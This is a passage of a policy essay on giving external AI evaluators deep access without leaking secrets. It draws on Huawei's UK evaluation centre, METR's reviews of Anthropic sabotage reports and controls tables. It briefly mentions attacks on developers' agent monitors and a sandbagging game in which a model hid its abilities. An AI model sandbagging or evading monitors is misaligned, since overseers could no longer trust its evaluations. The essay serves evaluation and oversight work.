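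The staff could do much more than an expert in a source-code room. Huawei had approved their building to hold all of its source code. The staff built their own analysis tools and tested equipment in copies they had set up of the phone companies' networks. In 2018, they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems.

One of their discoveries shows why this freedom was useful. In the software for a 4G base station, some functions had names suggesting that they copied memory safely, but other lines of code redefined them to use the unsafe method. An expert with a few printed pages might have seen only the names. The centre, which had all the code and the finished program, found that about 11% of the program's direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions.

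The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that the centre sends its results to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, so Huawei couldn't keep them to itself. If a problem is nationally significant, Huawei may get the full details later than the others, as happened in 2019. Few AI developers would accept this arrangement voluntarily, but it would make findings very hard to suppress.

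### Was it the same software?

Despite this access, the board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. Much of the problem was poor engineering, but the NCSC also couldn't be confident that the code in Banbury matched the code running in British networks.

The centre inspected source code, but phone networks run the compiled program, so the staff had to compile the code themselves and check that the result was equivalent to the version Huawei had released. Huawei's process made this extremely difficult because its build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could turn the same code into different programs. The staff managed a repeatable build for one product, but no British phone company could use that version because it didn't fit the rest of their systems.

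By the 2020 report, the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because each match came from a special project rather than from Huawei's routine way of making software. The centre also had many versions to check. In 2019, it had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four phone companies.

AI evaluators similarly need to check that the model they tested is the one customers get. Checking the weights is easier because they are already a finished file. Nobody has to rebuild anything, and two copies with the same checksum are almost certainly identical. But customers also get standing instructions, filters and sometimes a compressed version of the model, so evaluators would need a checksum for each part and proof that the service uses those parts. An enclave could provide that proof.

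Training data is much harder to match to the weights. To confirm that the data she searched had produced them, Ruth would have to train the model again, which would be far too expensive and probably wouldn't give exactly the same weights.

A match also wouldn't make the software safer, and the centre couldn't force Huawei to improve it. The British authorities first demanded better control of software versions in 2010. The centre reported many of the remaining problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings. In 2019, the board said that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems in the previous year's report.

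Huawei (2019) presented that report as good news, saying it confirmed that the company's technology had no "backdoors". The report said only that the NCSC didn't believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which is a weaker claim. Anyone could check this because the report was public. But a government can keep findings from the public as easily as a company can, and the government later stopped publishing the reports. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, none had come out since 2021, although the centre was still working.

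### Which controls fit which threat?

A centre like this is expensive, and many evaluations need less protection. Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for each of their security risks. They assign the technical controls to developers and most of the others to developers and evaluators jointly. They don't rate how much each control hinders an evaluation, so the table below groups some of the controls by how much they are likely to do so.

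| Threat | Controls that should cost little rigor | Controls that could cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Screening staff; no export of weights | Low query limits; destroying all data |
| Capability reconstruction | Keeping secret systems separate from the one under test | Interfaces built for one agreed task; bans on working for competitors |
| Safety bypass | Fine-tuning in an isolated copy; coordinated disclosure | Short windows for attacking the safeguards |
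| Weaponisation | Vetting; telling the developer about dangerous abilities within hours | Clearance rules that exclude a needed specialist |
| Accidental exposure | Security training; a plan for unexpected discoveries | Software that stops evaluators from saving their own notes |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys; alerts for unusual activity | Minimal permissions that take days to extend |
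| Access that stays open | Automatic expiry; a checklist for closing accounts | Expiry with no way to reopen access |

Hurel and colleagues also suggest legal protection for good-faith research. That could improve evaluations, because evaluators who fear a lawsuit may avoid the most revealing tests.

### Who should keep the machine?

The custodian who stores Ruth's sealed transcripts, like Delaware's escrow agent, could also keep her notes and search results while she works, so the developer can't read or erase them. This would barely reduce the rigor of her review, as long as she can open her files quickly.

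Giving the custodian the model is more ambitious, because the developer would have another copy of the weights to protect and someone would have to pay for the hardware to run it. Huawei's centre is encouraging because the company kept its most valuable code there under outside supervision. But Huawei owned the centre, so this doesn't show that an AI developer would trust an independent one.

### How quickly can Ruth get a new tool?

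The experts in the Ford case had to request a new tool ten business days in advance, which is longer than some AI evaluations last. Ruth needs an answer within a day, and permission by default unless the developer can name a specific risk, such as the tool sending data over the internet. If they disagree, a technical arbitrator whom both sides chose beforehand could decide the same afternoon. The developer could still block dangerous tools, but it could no longer keep a tool out by delaying its answer.

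Deadlines need someone to enforce them. Huawei had 12 weeks to deliver the hardware its evaluation centre requested, yet it was late with six of nine requests in 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board found that the delays hadn't harmed the centre's work, but an evaluator with a five-day visit couldn't absorb them. Two years earlier, Ernst & Young had sensibly suggested putting a "required by" date on every request and escalating any that were late.

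An AI model that runs offline would be one of the most useful tools to approve, because it can read far more than Ruth can, without sending anything out of the room. Analysts at Huawei's centre similarly couldn't have done their job without software that scanned all of the equipment's code. Ideally, the model would come from a different developer than the one under review. METR had to investigate the Hugging Face attack with the help of a model whose copies had taken part in it.

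The main drawback is that the model makes mistakes. Ruth could estimate how many problems it misses by hiding 50 transcripts with known problems among the others and counting how many it flags. If it flags 40, it probably misses about a fifth of problems like those. It may do worse on kinds of problem she didn't think to include, so she should also read a random sample of the transcripts herself. There is little public evidence yet of how well offline models work in closed AI evaluations.

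### Three weeks at the developer's office

Evaluators can also work inside the developer temporarily. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher at Anthropic had access to internal systems, which an outsider sending prompts would not have reached.

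This arrangement keeps secrets on the developer's computers, so a break-in at the evaluator exposes less. METR, an external evaluator, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key was only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

However, one or two people can't have every kind of expertise, and they may go easier on hosts they get to know personally. An annual audit like Ernst & Young's could catch a developer interfering with the evaluators' budget, but it probably wouldn't catch such leniency. Rotating the evaluators might help.

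Vetting can also exclude evaluators and delay reviews. Security clearance ruled out a significant number of potential recruits to Huawei's centre. If Ruth's specialist has to wait six months for clearance, the developer may have replaced the model by then. It would be better to vet a pool of evaluators in advance.

Relying on secure premises can also limit how many evaluations get done. The Huawei centre's staff could do their core work only in Banbury. When the pandemic limited how many could be in the building, product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

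### When should a first look lead to a deeper one?

A developer may be more willing to show its most sensitive material if evaluators ask for it only when they have a reason. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge. The NCSC did this on a visit to Huawei in Shanghai in 2018. Huawei described its process for managing software components and showed some evidence that staff followed it. The NCSC then picked one widely used component, OpenSSL, and had engineers search the live development database for it. This search revealed more than the presentation had, because it turned up an unmanageable number of permitted versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

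METR also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report in stages. After reading the full text and Anthropic's answers to a checklist, METR asked for more detail on five topics. One was how much more computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, after allowing for better training methods. Anthropic gave a little information about its method at first and more later, though METR couldn't directly verify the estimates. In response to another question, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained the model's reasoning. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic as saying that its work with METR had sped up some changes in its practices.

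Staged access can miss a well-hidden problem because nothing triggers the next stage. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the investigators were confident in Cedar after their first look, though it was one of the two models that were sandbagging. A rule that allowed fine-tuning only for suspicious models might have missed Cedar.

Evaluators therefore need some deep checks that don't depend on suspicion. The NCSC wanted Huawei's centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. It also insisted on choosing the products itself, and the board complained when a contractual matter limited that choice in 2020. An AI contract could combine the two approaches by promising Ruth fine-tuning within two days if a model does suspiciously badly at one skill, and by letting her pick one model a year for deep testing without giving a reason.

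### Do the redactions matter?

When a developer redacts parts of a published report, an outside reviewer who has read the full version can tell readers whether the missing parts would change their minds, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, differences between models, and the state of its internal research.

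METR considered only two of the redacted subjects material to its assessment: the estimates of computing power and the differences between Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but recommended a summary, and the final report mentioned that Anthropic had shared the information. This is much more useful to readers than a general statement that the redactions were reasonable. Each cut was marked, so readers also knew that the rest of the text was complete.

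The check has since become fairly regular. For Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its report on four companies, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

The risk to the developer is small because only a few outsiders see its secrets. But the report can still mislead someone who reads all of it. METR tried to reduce the risk of misleading readers by asking Anthropic to let its employees see the company's answers to the checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The developer also chooses the reviewer. A favourable verdict would be more convincing if a regulator or an independent board made that choice.

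### What could replace the costliest restrictions?

Of the substitutes in this table, marked redactions have the best record in AI so far, while neutral logs and independent custody are mostly still proposals.

| Restriction | What it protects | What it can hide | Less costly substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies of anything | Weights and trade secrets | The evidence for a finding | Ban copies of weights, but let evaluators keep ordinary transcripts |
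| Fixed list of tools | Data that a tool might leak | Faults that only another tool would catch | Allow offline tools unless the developer names a risk within a day |
| No internet in the room | Secrets in search terms | Innocent explanations | Public reference material and an AI model on the local machine |
| Prompts only | Weights and design | Abilities the model conceals | Fine-tuning on an isolated copy |
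| One short visit | Staff time and the release date | Rare faults and late clues | An early start, with a right to return |
| Deleting all records | Hazardous details | Errors and incidents that surface later | Sealed storage with a custodian |
| A few named people | Secrets that could spread | Problems only a specialist would recognise | A pool of specialists vetted in advance |
| Developer reads every query | The model, against theft and misuse | Problems that evaluators avoid testing for | A neutral party who holds the log |
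| Developer approves the report | Trade secrets and dangerous details | Unwelcome conclusions | Marked redactions that an outsider checks |
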